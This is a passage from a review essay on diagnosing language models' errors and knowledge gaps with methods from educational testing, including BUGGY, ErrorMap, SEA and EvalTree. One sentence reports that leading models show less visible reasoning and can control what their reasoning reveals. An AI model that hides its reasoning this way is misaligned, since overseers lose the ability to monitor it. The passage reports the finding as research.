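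In a second experiment, Cui and colleagues gave the models three solved examples before each question. The examples were prerequisite questions, questions on the same concept, questions with similar wording, or questions chosen at random. The researchers argue that prerequisite examples should help if models use knowledge as the theory says learners do. On the 1,417 questions with enough examples of each kind, prerequisite examples changed accuracy by −0.56 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, +0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B and +0.50 for Qwen3-80B. Each change amounts to about ten questions or fewer. Examples on the same concept or with similar wording helped most, and random examples often did as well as prerequisites.

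Cui and colleagues infer that models match patterns instead of building on basic knowledge. But a model that already knows how to add has little to gain from three solved additions, however well organised its knowledge is. A pupil who can already add would probably also learn more from a solved problem of the same type as the question. The experiment didn't include pupils, so it doesn't show a difference between models and people.

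The third experiment asked whether models at least share a structure of their own. If they do, a stronger model should know nearly everything that a weaker one knows. The researchers measured this with an overlap coefficient, the number of questions both got right divided by the number the weaker one got right. They then adjusted it for chance:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the stronger model's accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 questions, one model gets 90 right, another gets 60 right, and 57 questions are answered correctly by both. The overlap is 57/60 = 0.95. Chance alone would give p = 0.90, so the adjusted overlap is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.5.

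Groups of weak, average and strong pupils overlapped almost perfectly with one another. Open models overlapped fairly strongly, and Cui and colleagues suspect this is because developers trained them on much of the same text. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude, however, had an adjusted overlap of only 0.38.

Each group contained 30% of the pupils, or about 5,400, and the paper counted a question as known if the group's average on it was above 50%. With averages like these, the strong group can know every question the weak group knows even if individual pupils have very different gaps. Suppose weak pupils get 80% of the easy questions right and 45% of the hard ones, while strong pupils get 95% and 75%. The weak group then "knows" only the easy questions and the strong group knows them all, although many weak pupils solve hard questions that some strong pupils fail. The models' results were not averaged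 in this way. The result shows that questions rank similarly in difficulty for weak and strong pupils, which is a much weaker claim than that every strong pupil knows what every weak one knows.

### Must every reasoner learn addition first?

Cui and colleagues argue that the prerequisites apply to any reliable reasoner, because they belong to mathematics and not to human psychology. They say a model that fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3 has probably recalled the second answer or matched a pattern. This argument is persuasive where one calculation contains another. For example, anyone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper has to add the partial results, and so does a model that writes out this method.

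However, school standards contain other kinds of dependency. Some reflect only the order in which children find ideas manageable, and a model need not follow that order. Many problems can also be solved in more than one way. A pupil may solve a puzzle about chickens and rabbits in a cage by supposing that all the animals are chickens, while a model may set up two equations. Even 3 × 3 is a doubtful case, since children learn their multiplication tables by heart and nobody takes this as a sign that they can't reason.

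The experiment also tests a theory about the order of concepts by comparing individual questions. A long addition with carrying can be harder than a simple multiplication, so a learner with perfectly ordered knowledge may fail the first and pass the second. Cui and colleagues accept this as an explanation for some of the pupils' violations but regard the models' violations as probable signs of pattern matching, although the same explanation should apply to both. A more direct test would give a model an advanced question and then the exact smaller calculations that its own solution used. If the model failed those calculations, it would be hard to attribute the failure to a different solution method or a harder prerequisite question.

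The dispute over prerequisites is part of a wider one about human tests for AI, in which two papers that share the main title *Position* appear to take opposite sides. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop using human tests and develop new ones for AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Test makers choose and calibrate items on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the scores may lose their meaning outside it. The condition for carrying a test over is measurement invariance:

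F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

This means that for test-takers with the same level y of the trait ξ, the distribution of answers X doesn't depend on their group g. Differential item functioning is a failure of this condition on a single item.

Sühr and colleagues use a personality test as their main example, and the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also cites evidence that personality tests measure different things in people and models. The objection is weaker for arithmetic. It is unclear whether a model has a personality, but 5/6 is the right answer to ½ + ⅓ for people and models alike, and the share of such sums that a model gets right is a fact about the model. The doubt is whether those answers reflect a skill that the model would also use on other sums.

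Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluation should adopt the statistical methods of human testing. They propose to estimate each item's difficulty from models' answers rather than people's, so that an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average model. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) also separates the methods from the tests themselves, and warns that nobody knows which human traits exist in AI systems or whether those traits affect behaviour in the same way.

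Calibrating on models avoids the assumption that they fail like pupils, but it requires a population of models that are similar enough to compare. Sühr and colleagues doubt that such a population exists. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer could raise a model's score considerably by training it further on law, but it would be odd to say that the model had become more intelligent in general.

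## Error analysis of wrong answers and explanations

Skill profiles, subscores and prerequisite tests all start from grades, so they treat every wrong answer to ½ + ⅓ alike. Error analysis also uses what the test-taker wrote. A pupil who answers 2/5 has probably followed a faulty rule, adding the numerators and then the denominators, and needs a lesson on fractions. A pupil who answers 4/6 seems to have found the common denominator and then added 3 and 2 incorrectly, which may be just a slip.

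### Faulty rules in arithmetic

BUGGY, the program that Brown and Burton introduced in 1978, is based on the idea that a pupil who gets sums wrong is often following a faulty rule correctly. One common faulty rule, which Ben Zeev uses as an example, is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. On 63 − 29, the pupil takes 3 from 9 and 2 from 6, and writes 46 instead of 34. On 671 − 28, the same rule gives 657 instead of 643. On 58 − 23, it gives the right answer because no column requires borrowing.

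A pupil who only takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column would answer 657 to 671 − 28. A second faulty rule, taking away 1 wherever the bottom number has no digit, would explain an answer of 557.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call such a rule a bug. They say a pupil has a bug only if it predicts, across a whole test, both which items the pupil will miss and the digits of the wrong answers. A mastery profile predicts only which items the pupil will miss.

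Teachers can easily overlook a bug. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil whose teacher thought for much of a school year that the pupil's errors were random. In any column that added up to ten or more, the pupil wrote down the carried 1 and forgot the units digit. On a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, the pupil set up the sum correctly but got 3,191, because 5 + 8 = 13 became 1, 7 + 2 became 9, 9 + 8 = 17 became 1, and 2 + 1 became 3. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that the pupil had trouble with word problems too. A Q-matrix that listed "word problems" as a skill for this item could have led a cognitive diagnosis model to the same mistake.

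### Pupils who change their rules

Many pupils don't keep the same bug, so a teacher cannot always diagnose it once and then correct it. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports how many pupils in one study had a stable subtraction bug and how many had none. The last row of the table shows the remainder.

| | Third grade | Fourth grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
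| Stable bug | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| No bug | 19% | 39% | 60% |
| Neither | 32% | 34% | 27% |

Between a quarter and a third of each grade therefore made errors that no stable bug explained. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports a higher failure rate for programs that diagnose subtraction errors, which could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

VanLehn argues that the pupil has a stable gap in knowledge and gets round it in different ways. American textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column sums such as 65 − 19. In these sums, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so a pupil can't tell which description matters. On 365 − 109 the two descriptions point to different columns, and the pupil gets stuck. The pupil may then borrow from the tens, which gives the correct answer, 256; borrow from the hundreds,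 which gives 166; or add ten to the units without taking anything away elsewhere, which gives 266.

In one test that VanLehn prints, a pupil failed to take anything away on three problems, borrowed correctly on the next two that raised the difficulty, and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven later ones. Most of the errors come from not knowing where to borrow, though the pupil would seem erratic to anyone looking for a single rule.

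Brown and VanLehn had made this idea testable by predicting that pupils would switch only between bugs that work around the same difficulty. They admit that evidence of bugs changing left them in "shock and disbelief", because bugs in computer programs do not change. But the basic version of their theory could derive only 22 of the 89 subtraction bugs in their catalogue, and an extension that they had fitted to the data could derive 43.

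Some bugs persist. Many pupils with a stable bug had the same one two days later, and a few had it six months later. Pupils also change rules in topics other than subtraction. Tatsuoka and colleagues gave 180 seventh-graders an adaptive test on signed numbers, and quite a number switched rules, sometimes from a wrong rule to the right one and sometimes from the right one to a wrong one.

The pronoun test by Webb and colleagues, in which each wrong option represented a specific misconception, had worse results. Pupils did not choose consistently on matched items, and the reasons they gave were no more consistent. The researchers concluded that neither the choices nor the reasons could be used to diagnose specific errors. Pupils may choose an option for reasons other than the misconception it was written to represent.

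### What would show a systematic error in a model

This history suggests that an evaluator should check whether an error recurs before saying that a language model has a misconception. Suppose a model answers 63 − 29 with 46. One wrong answer could be a slip, so the evaluator asks again in twenty new conversations. If the model answers 46 in eighteen of them, the error is stable for this prompt. The evaluator has to leave the model's usual randomness on, because without it the model can give the same answer every time even when 34 and 46 are almost equally likely.

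The error might still depend on how the question is presented. To check this, the evaluator can turn the sum into a story about marbles, write it in a column, or reorder any answer options. In the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT no longer said that "logic" comes from Latin when Greek was moved up one place in the list of options.

Matched items show whether a wrong answer comes from a rule. Subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 53 for 84 − 37 and 657 for 671 − 28, both wrong, but 35 for 58 − 23, which is correct. A model that gives all three of these answers is probably following the rule. If it gets 84 − 37 right, it may instead have learned a single wrong answer from a text.

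Matched questions give weaker evidence when they are multiple-choice. Suppose a model misses five matched questions with four options each, and each time picks the wrong option that a certain misconception predicts. If it were choosing among the three wrong options at random, this would happen once in 243 times (3⁵). But if an evaluator looks through 18 possible misconceptions after seeing the answers, the probability of a false alarm could be as high as 7%. The evaluator therefore needs to name the misconception in advance or confirm it on new questions.

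VanLehn's pupil shows that wrong answers can be worth analyzing even when they vary. A model that answers 365 − 109 with 166 in some runs and 266 in others has no stable rule, but both errors involve borrowing. An evaluator can look for such a pattern by grouping wrong answers according to the step where they depart from a correct solution.

Repeated runs are useful for error analysis only if the evaluator keeps the answers as well as the grades. Kuang and colleagues collected ten responses to each of their accounting questions but averaged the grades. A model that chose the same wrong option ten times and one that spread its choices over all three wrong options would both score 0.

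### Which wrong options models choose

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared how models and students respond to distractors, whereas the comparisons in the previous section mostly concerned which questions people and models find hard. They found a moderate correlation between the probability a model gives to each distractor and the share of students who choose it. When models answered wrongly, both small and large ones were more likely to choose the distractor that students chose most often.

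This fits the idea that models pick up common misconceptions from human-written text. But the most popular distractor may also attract anyone who is unsure simply because it looks most like the right answer or repeats a phrase from the question. To find out if a model shares the students' misconception, a researcher would need matched questions in which the same misconception leads to options that look quite different.

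Models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

A third is too low a baseline if one distractor is more tempting than the others. When two models choose independently, the chance that they agree is the sum of the squares of the options' shares:

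| How wrong answers divide among three distractors | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 38% |
| 75%, 15%, 10% | 60% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 82% |

If three quarters of the wrong answers to a typical question went to one distractor, unrelated models would agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. But tempting options can't fully explain this agreement, because Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

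Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the agreement between accurate models on wrong answers. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and good models give the correct answer to all 20. Those 20 questions make up 5% of the recorded errors for a model marked wrong on 400 questions, but 40% for a model marked wrong on only 50. The good models will also appear to have chosen the same wrong option on each of the 20. An evaluator should check the key before diagnosing an error that the best models share.

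### A catalogue of model errors

Many benchmarks ask for longer answers, in which an evaluator can look for the place where the model went wrong. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, automated this search. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of error types that it produced from the answers of 83 models on 35 datasets. The method has five steps:

1. Give a language model, the analyst, a question and another model's wrong answer, along with the reference answer and some correct answers from other models if these exist.
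2. Have the analyst list what a correct solution needs and check the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage.
3. Have it name the first major error and give the error a short label.
4. Have a language model group the labels into categories, revising the categories as it sees more labels.
5. Assign every error to a category.

The researchers applied this to about 7,000 wrong answers, roughly a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, and got 17 categories. The table lists the seven most common in order, with shortened descriptions.

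| Category | Description |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning error | Draws a wrong inference or applies the wrong steps |
| Missing required element | Leaves out something the task asked for |
| Computation error | Miscalculates or derives a result wrongly |
| Incorrect identification | Mistakes one object, concept or attribute for another |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstands what the task requires |
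| Output formatting error | Breaks the rules for the form of the answer |
| Irrelevant content | Adds material that the answer doesn't need |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues were surprised to find omissions so high on the list, since researchers seldom discuss them. When they read these answers, they found that the models had usually answered only part of the question or ignored one of its conditions. A total score doesn't distinguish a model that often makes such omissions from one that can't do the mathematics, although the two need different improvements.

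The order of the list depends on the datasets and models sampled. The datasets included medical tasks, tables, programming and the use of software tools, which give a model many more instructions to overlook than short history questions would. Weak models also have more influence than strong ones, because the researchers sampled errors in proportion to each model's failures. A model that fails 60% of a dataset contributes three times as many errors as one that fails 20%.

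The sample is also too small for fine comparisons between models, averaging about 84 errors per model. If a category makes up 20% of a model's errors, its share of a random sample of 84 could easily fall anywhere from 11% to 29%. An evaluator who wants to compare two particular models can avoid this problem by running ErrorMap on all of their errors. The researchers used the method to compare two versions of Google's Gemini.

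ErrorMap records only the first major error in an answer, which can mislead a developer. Suppose a model has to find the price of 4 pens at £3 and 6 notebooks at £5 with a 10% discount. It writes 12 + 30 = 44, omits the discount and answers £44. ErrorMap would probably record a computation error, but correcting it would give £42 instead of the correct £37.80. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the first error because later steps usually depend on it, but here the missing discount does not depend on the addition error.

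The categories also overlap more than the researchers suggest. Their definition of a computation error includes "faulty derivations", which could equally be errors of logic. Specification misinterpretation includes badly formatted inputs, which resemble formatting errors. Two analysts could therefore agree on what went wrong in an answer but still categorize it differently.

ErrorMap examines only failures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues justify this by saying that success on a task proves competence, whereas failure can have many causes. But Tatsuoka and her co-authors had shown in 1980 that a right answer doesn't prove competence, since a pupil using a wrong rule can still get 6 + 4 right. ErrorAtlas therefore leaves out faulty methods that happen to reach the correct result.

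### Do people agree on what caused an error?

An error category is reliable only if the judgement that assigns it is reliable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report checking the accuracy and robustness of their method's stages. Two other studies from 2026 show that this judgement can be hard, though both concern students' wrong answers rather than models'.

In *Experiences in Reverse Engineering Student Mistakes Using Generative AI*, Ebling and Moores (2026) used an exam question on how a computer's processor divides its time between programs. The 89 students at the US Military Academy had to work out the running order of five programs, A to E, under four scheduling policies. Under one policy, round robin, each program runs for two units of time and then goes to the back of the queue. The students gave 120 wrong answers, 64 of them distinct. The table shows the correct order for round robin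 and two common wrong answers, with one letter for each unit of time.

| | Running order |
|---|---|
| Correct | AABB CCAA BBDD CCAA BEDC CAAC AA |
| 13 students | AABB CCDD AABB CCDE AABC CAAC AA |
| 3 students | AABB CCDD AABB ECCD AABC CAAC AA |

Each wrong answer follows exactly from a simple faulty rule. The 13 students' answer results from cycling through the programs in alphabetical order, skipping any that have finished or not yet arrived. The other three students' answer results from letting each new arrival run next. The two rules give the same order for the first twelve units and differ only after program E arrives. Without E in the question, all 16 students would have given the same answer, and the examiner could not have told which rule each had used.

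Only eight of the 64 wrong answers came from three or more students, so most were less helpful. The two instructors each wrote an explanation for every distinct answer, then compared their explanations.

| Policy | Distinct wrong answers | Instructors agreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 2 | 100% |
| Shortest time to completion first | 11 | 82% |
| Round robin | 20 | 65% |
| Multi-level feedback queue | 31 | 58% |

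Overall, they agreed on about 42 of the 64, or two thirds, and settled the rest by discussion. Both taught the subject and were explaining answers to a single question, so one should not expect better agreement from people who label errors across 35 datasets.

Ebling and Moores then gave each wrong answer to ChatGPT 4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rated the explanations. They rated 63.5% as useless or marginal, meaning the explanation accounted for less than half of the student's answer. Claude did uniformly badly on the hardest policy, and without Claude the figure was 50%. When they also left out answers with only random errors, ChatGPT and Gemini gave good or great explanations 60% of the time. These two models did best on systematic errors that the instructors had first disagreed about, where 10 of 12 explanations were good or great, compared with 19 of 36 where the instructors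 had agreed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model can detect a pattern that one of two experts misses.

The ratings depend on the opinion of the same two instructors. This kind of error can be checked more strictly, with the method Brown and VanLehn used. An evaluator can write the proposed rule as a short program, run it, and see if it reproduces the student's answer letter by letter. A label such as "logical reasoning error" can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict any particular answer.

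### Sub-scores that repeat one another

A grader can score several qualities of an answer separately instead of giving it one label. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) examined how the language models DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded 3,041 answers by 79 Spanish students to 50 open questions in computer science. Each model scored every answer for coverage, reasoning and terminology, and added a comment. The models' total scores correlated fairly well with the instructor's grades (0.79 to 0.82).

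The sub-scores were less useful. The correlations between them ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, so a student with a high score for coverage almost always had a high score for reasoning too. Zhao and colleagues calculated a variance inflation factor for each sub-score, which is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other sub-scores predict. The factor for Qwen's coverage score was 44.6, so R² was about 0.98 and the other sub-scores failed to predict only about 2% of the variation in that score.

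Some of this overlap may be real, because students who know more facts about a topic probably also reason about it better. The instructor gave only one grade per answer, so the study can't show how closely the three qualities correlate when a person scores them. Even so, a score that can be predicted almost perfectly from the others can't reveal a separate weakness.

The comments had a similar fault. The models usually listed what a student had left out, but seldom identified anything the student had misunderstood.

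| Share of comments that | Instructor | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Mention missing content | 78% | 60–89% |
| Suggest an improvement | 16% | 75–92% |
| Point out a misconception | 15% | 5–7% |
| Point out a misconception, for grades 0 to 2 | 31% | 5–7% |

Zhao and colleagues counted misconceptions by searching the comments for words such as "incorrect" and "confused". They checked a sample by hand, but such a search can miss a comment that corrects a mistake politely, and the models' comments were much more positive in tone than the instructor's. The instructor's comments were also more than twice as long, at 59 words on average, which left more room for a diagnosis. These differences probably exaggerate the gap in misconception counts, though phrasing alone is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold difference on the weakest answers.

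The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at diagnosis. ErrorMap also gives its analyst model more help, including correct solutions by other models and an instruction to quote evidence. But the results suggest that an automated catalogue could overstate how common omissions are if its analyst model detects them more readily than misunderstandings. "Missing required element" is the second most common category in ErrorAtlas. Having people label a sample of the same errors without seeing the analyst model's labels would show how much of that ranking comes from the analyst model.

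### Grading whole pieces of work

Manual error analysis is slow, but it can find faults that benchmarks don't test for. The research group Epoch AI has tried it on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers often limit benchmarks to tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch instead judges the models' work by the standards it expects of people. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, in October 2026. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

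*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but when their work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

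Hong also reports that, in the research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A multiple-choice benchmark could hardly reveal these faults, because it supplies the options and ends when the model picks one. Knowing these faults is also more useful to someone supervising a model than knowing a percentage, because they can, for example, ask for a second attempt if they know the model relies on its first.

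The 17-point gap needs more caution than the description of the faults. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, two tasks on which one model did well and the other failed almost completely would be enough to produce it. The finished work shows the faults but not their cause. A model might rely on its first attempt because it can't tell that the attempt is poor, or because its training rewarded quick answers. Its preference for its own output over better human work suggests poor judgement, but an evaluator could test this directly by asking the model to revise and checking whether the work improves.

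### Written reasoning as evidence of a cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always show where an error came from. An explanation given after the answer is the weakest evidence, because the model may be justifying a choice it has already made, as Zhang and colleagues suspected of the explanations they graded in 2023. Reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it, but may not. For example, a model may write 7 × 8 = 54 and then use 56 in the next line, so the written error has no effect on the answer. A model may also recognise a question from its training text, recall a wrong answer and write steps that lead to it. An analyst who labels the mistake in those steps will miss the real cause, which is the recalled answer.

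An evaluator can test a suspected cause by changing it. In the example of the pens and notebooks, the evaluator cuts off the model's response just after "12 + 30 = 44", changes 44 to 42, and has the model continue from there twenty times. The evaluator also runs twenty continuations from the unedited text, because a model sometimes corrects its own mistake, or makes a different one, when it runs again. If the model reaches £37.80 in 17 of the edited runs and 2 of the unedited runs, the addition error caused the wrong answer. If the edited runs mostly end at £42, the missing discount is the more important error.

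This test requires reasoning that the evaluator can see, and models now show less of it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported in December that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An analyst who receives only a final answer cannot locate the first major error, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many tasks for this reason. For such answers, an evaluator has to work as BUGGY did, by choosing questions on which different faulty rules would lead to different wrong answers.

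## Searching for knowledge gaps and training on them

A fixed test can reveal gaps only in the subjects it covers. For example, the FinEval questions that Kuang and colleagues labelled don't cover almost half of their accounting concepts, so a model could answer every question correctly while knowing nothing about those concepts. Since 2024, several teams have written programs that search for questions a model fails, instead of scoring it on a fixed set.

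*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom et al., 2024) treats benchmark writing as an optimisation problem. The evaluator specifies the qualities the questions should have, such as difficulty and topic importance, and GPT-4 repeatedly proposes and refines descriptions of possible question sets. Models made 22% more errors on the resulting questions than on existing benchmarks. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) has one model act as a scientist and invent tasks for another model, or for itself, to find surprising successes as well as failures.

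### How SEA searches Wikipedia

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search for facts that a model gets wrong. Their method, SEA (stochastic error ascent), uses English Wikipedia, which they divide into 28.8 million passages. Asking 25 questions about each passage would take 720 million questions, so SEA looks near the failures it has already found:

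1. Pick 40 passages from across Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about each passage, including reworded versions, for a total of 25. The model under test answers them without seeing the passage.
3. Count the passage as a failure if the model gets more than half of the answers wrong.
4. Use embeddings to find articles that resemble the failures, then the most similar passages within those articles. Take up to 50 passages for each failure and draw the next 40 at random from all of these.
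5. Link each failure to the similar failures that the search finds next. In the resulting graph, calculate the average error rate of all the failures that descend from each passage, and stop searching near passages where it is below 50%.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The rewording makes it less likely that one awkward phrase causes a failure. The graph helps keep the search out of dead ends. Only passages with an error rate above 50% enter the graph, so the rule in step 5 presumably removes passages that led to no further failures. When Song and colleagues replaced the similar passages with random ones, the share of wrong answers barely rose during the search.

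Many of the facts are obscure. GPT-4o failed questions about the year James B. Stump received a doctorate from Boston University and the museum that hosted an exhibition called "Six Feet Under" in 2007 and 2008. Few users would need either answer. AutoBencher is designed to limit this by targeting important topics, whereas SEA targets only errors.

### How many errors, at what cost

Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery and 26.7% more than AutoBencher. The 40.7 is hard to interpret because it compares failed Wikipedia passages with failed tasks, and because Automated Capability Discovery was not searching only for failures. It is also an average of the ratios for seven models, which include 82 for GPT-4o (247 failed passages and 3 failed tasks) and 16 for DeepSeek-R1 (203 and 13). Dividing the total counts, 1,779 and 56, gives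 32.

The comparison with AutoBencher is fairer because both methods supplied the same number of questions. Eight models got an average of 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's.

SEA's reported cost per error was also much lower, at $0.006 compared with $0.054 for AutoBencher and $3.595 for Automated Capability Discovery. But the $0.006 seems to be the cost of one wrong answer, not one failed passage. In the search for GPT-4o's errors, it cost about $33 to write 20,000 questions and $8 to answer them. If GPT-4o got 34% of them wrong, its error rate in the AutoBencher comparison, each wrong answer cost $0.006. Each of the 247 failed passages cost about $0.17, which makes SEA roughly 22 times cheaper than Automated Capability Discovery, not 599 times as the paper reports.

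Five college students compared 1,000 of the questions with their source passages and found that every answer was present and correct. They did not check whether each question had only one right answer for someone who couldn't see the passage.

Another result raises doubts about what the failures mean. Song and colleagues took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had missed and added the relevant fact to the prompt. GPT-4o still got only 28.6% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the model relies on its memory even when the prompt contradicts it. A fault in the test is at least as likely an explanation, since GPT-4o can normally answer a question about a text it has just read. For example, the original prompt included an instruction to put the answer in a box, but the new one did not, so a script that checked only boxed answers would have missed correct ones.

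The search may also find questions that are hard for every model. DeepSeek-V3 got 49% of the questions from its own search right, but three of the six other models tested on them did worse. Those questions are little help in identifying gaps specific to DeepSeek-V3.

### Why a search for failures can't measure how common they are

SEA selects more questions where errors are likely, so its error rate doesn't measure the model's knowledge of Wikipedia as a whole. Suppose a knowledge base has 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 are about small art exhibitions. Models A and B both fail 60% of the exhibition passages, but A fails 5% of the other passages and B fails 20%. An evaluator can test only 800 passages. The search soon finds the exhibition passages and selects 700 of the 800 from them.

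| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Failures in 800 random passages | about 44 | about 163 |
| Failures in 800 searched passages | about 425 (53%) | about 440 (55%) |

The search makes the two models' knowledge gaps look almost equal in size, although B fails nearly four times as often. A bigger budget would not fix this if the search kept returning to similar passages. The random sample estimates both models' failure rates well but includes only about eight exhibition passages, too few to reveal the weakness there. An evaluator can use the search to find a weak topic, then estimate failure rates by testing random passages from that topic and from the whole knowledge base.

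Statisticians can sometimes correct an uneven sample by weighting. If a passage had ten times the usual chance of selection, they count it as a tenth of a passage. This requires knowing each passage's chance of selection, and it can't make up for passages that had no chance of being selected. Adaptive tests such as SkillEval's also use earlier answers to choose questions, but they account for each question's difficulty when estimating ability.

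The starting passages also affect which topics look weak. When Song and colleagues began with passages from all 13 categories, GPT-4o's failures were mainly in culture and the arts. When they began with random passages, the main topics of failure across six models included baseball, American football, railway projects and Russian districts. They interpret the second list as evidence of systematic weaknesses in sport and health. But Wikipedia has so many articles on sports teams and seasons that a random start will often lead there. To show a weakness in baseball, they would need to compare its failure rate with those of other topics, not just count failures.

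### Finding weak branches with EvalTree

A benchmark with a fixed set of questions avoids this problem, at least within the subjects it covers, because the evaluator knows how many questions of each kind the model answered correctly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange such questions in a tree:

1. A language model describes the capability that each question requires in a short phrase.
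2. A second model computes an embedding of each phrase.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into two to ten groups with similar phrases, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, and so on.
4. Working from the smallest groups upwards, a language model writes a description of each branch from the descriptions of its parts.

The result resembles a table of contents with a score beside each heading. On MATH, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

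To find weaknesses, the evaluator sets a threshold, such as 40%, and tests whether the model's accuracy on each branch is significantly lower. A branch of 30 questions counts as weak if the model gets 7 or fewer right (23%), because a model with a true accuracy of 40% would do that badly only about 4% of the time. With 300 questions, 105 right answers (35%) would be low enough. EvalTree reports a branch only if all its sizeable sub-branches are also weak. If a model does badly in algebra as a whole but well in basic operations, the program searches further down the tree for the part that causes the low score.

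With hundreds of branches, some will look weak by chance. If 100 branches had a true accuracy of exactly 40%, the test could wrongly flag up to five. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this, but after building a tree from 4,000 MATH questions, they assigned another 1,000 to its branches as a check. Accuracy on the new questions in weak branches was generally below the threshold, so chance alone does not explain the weaknesses. The weak branches could still cover topics on which every model scores poorly.

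Zeng and colleagues also simulated a model with ten known weaknesses. It had a 70% chance of correctly answering a question that involved none of them, and in one version each weakness a question involved divided that chance by five. When EvalTree reported ten weaknesses, about 71% of the questions they covered involved a real weakness, and they covered about 81% of all the questions that did. A method that sorts questions into one level of categories found nearly all the affected questions, but only 35% of the questions it flagged involved a real weakness.

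A weak branch can also reveal a fault in the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a branch described as inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the requests there were for toxic content. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 had lost votes for refusing these requests, and a developer would not want to train it to stop refusing them.

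### Training as a test of a diagnosis

If a diagnosis is right, training on the diagnosed gap should help more than the same amount of training on something else. The 1992 ETS report on rule-space diagnoses set out to apply the same idea to pupils. This is easier with a model, because researchers can copy the model, train each copy differently and compare the results.

Zeng and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and with an older DeepSeek programming model on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks. EvalTree found nine weaknesses in the first model and five in the second. GPT-4o mini then wrote 128 training questions about them, with answers. For the control, it wrote the same number from a general description of the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues also trained other copies of the models on questions about weaknesses found by two rival methods.

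Training on questions based on the weaknesses EvalTree found raised Llama's accuracy from 48.7% to 52.4%, a gain 2.5 times as large as the control's. The programming model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. In both cases, EvalTree's questions helped more than those based on the rival diagnoses. Zeng and colleagues repeated the training five times, and the averages had a standard error of about 0.3 points.

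The way the tree is built can matter as much as the decision to target weaknesses. A different clustering method cut the programming model's gain from 7.7 points to 4.2, leaving it at 33.4%. It seems unlikely that 128 examples taught either model much new mathematics or programming, but they may have helped the models use knowledge they already had. Tests of internal knowledge address this possibility more directly.

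The most direct control would have been a copy trained on branches where the model was already strong, but the experiment didn't include one. Weak branches tend to contain harder questions, and GPT-4o mini was given five questions from a weak branch as examples each time it wrote a new one, so its questions were probably harder than the control's. Training on harder questions might have helped regardless of topic.

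### Finding gaps without an answer key

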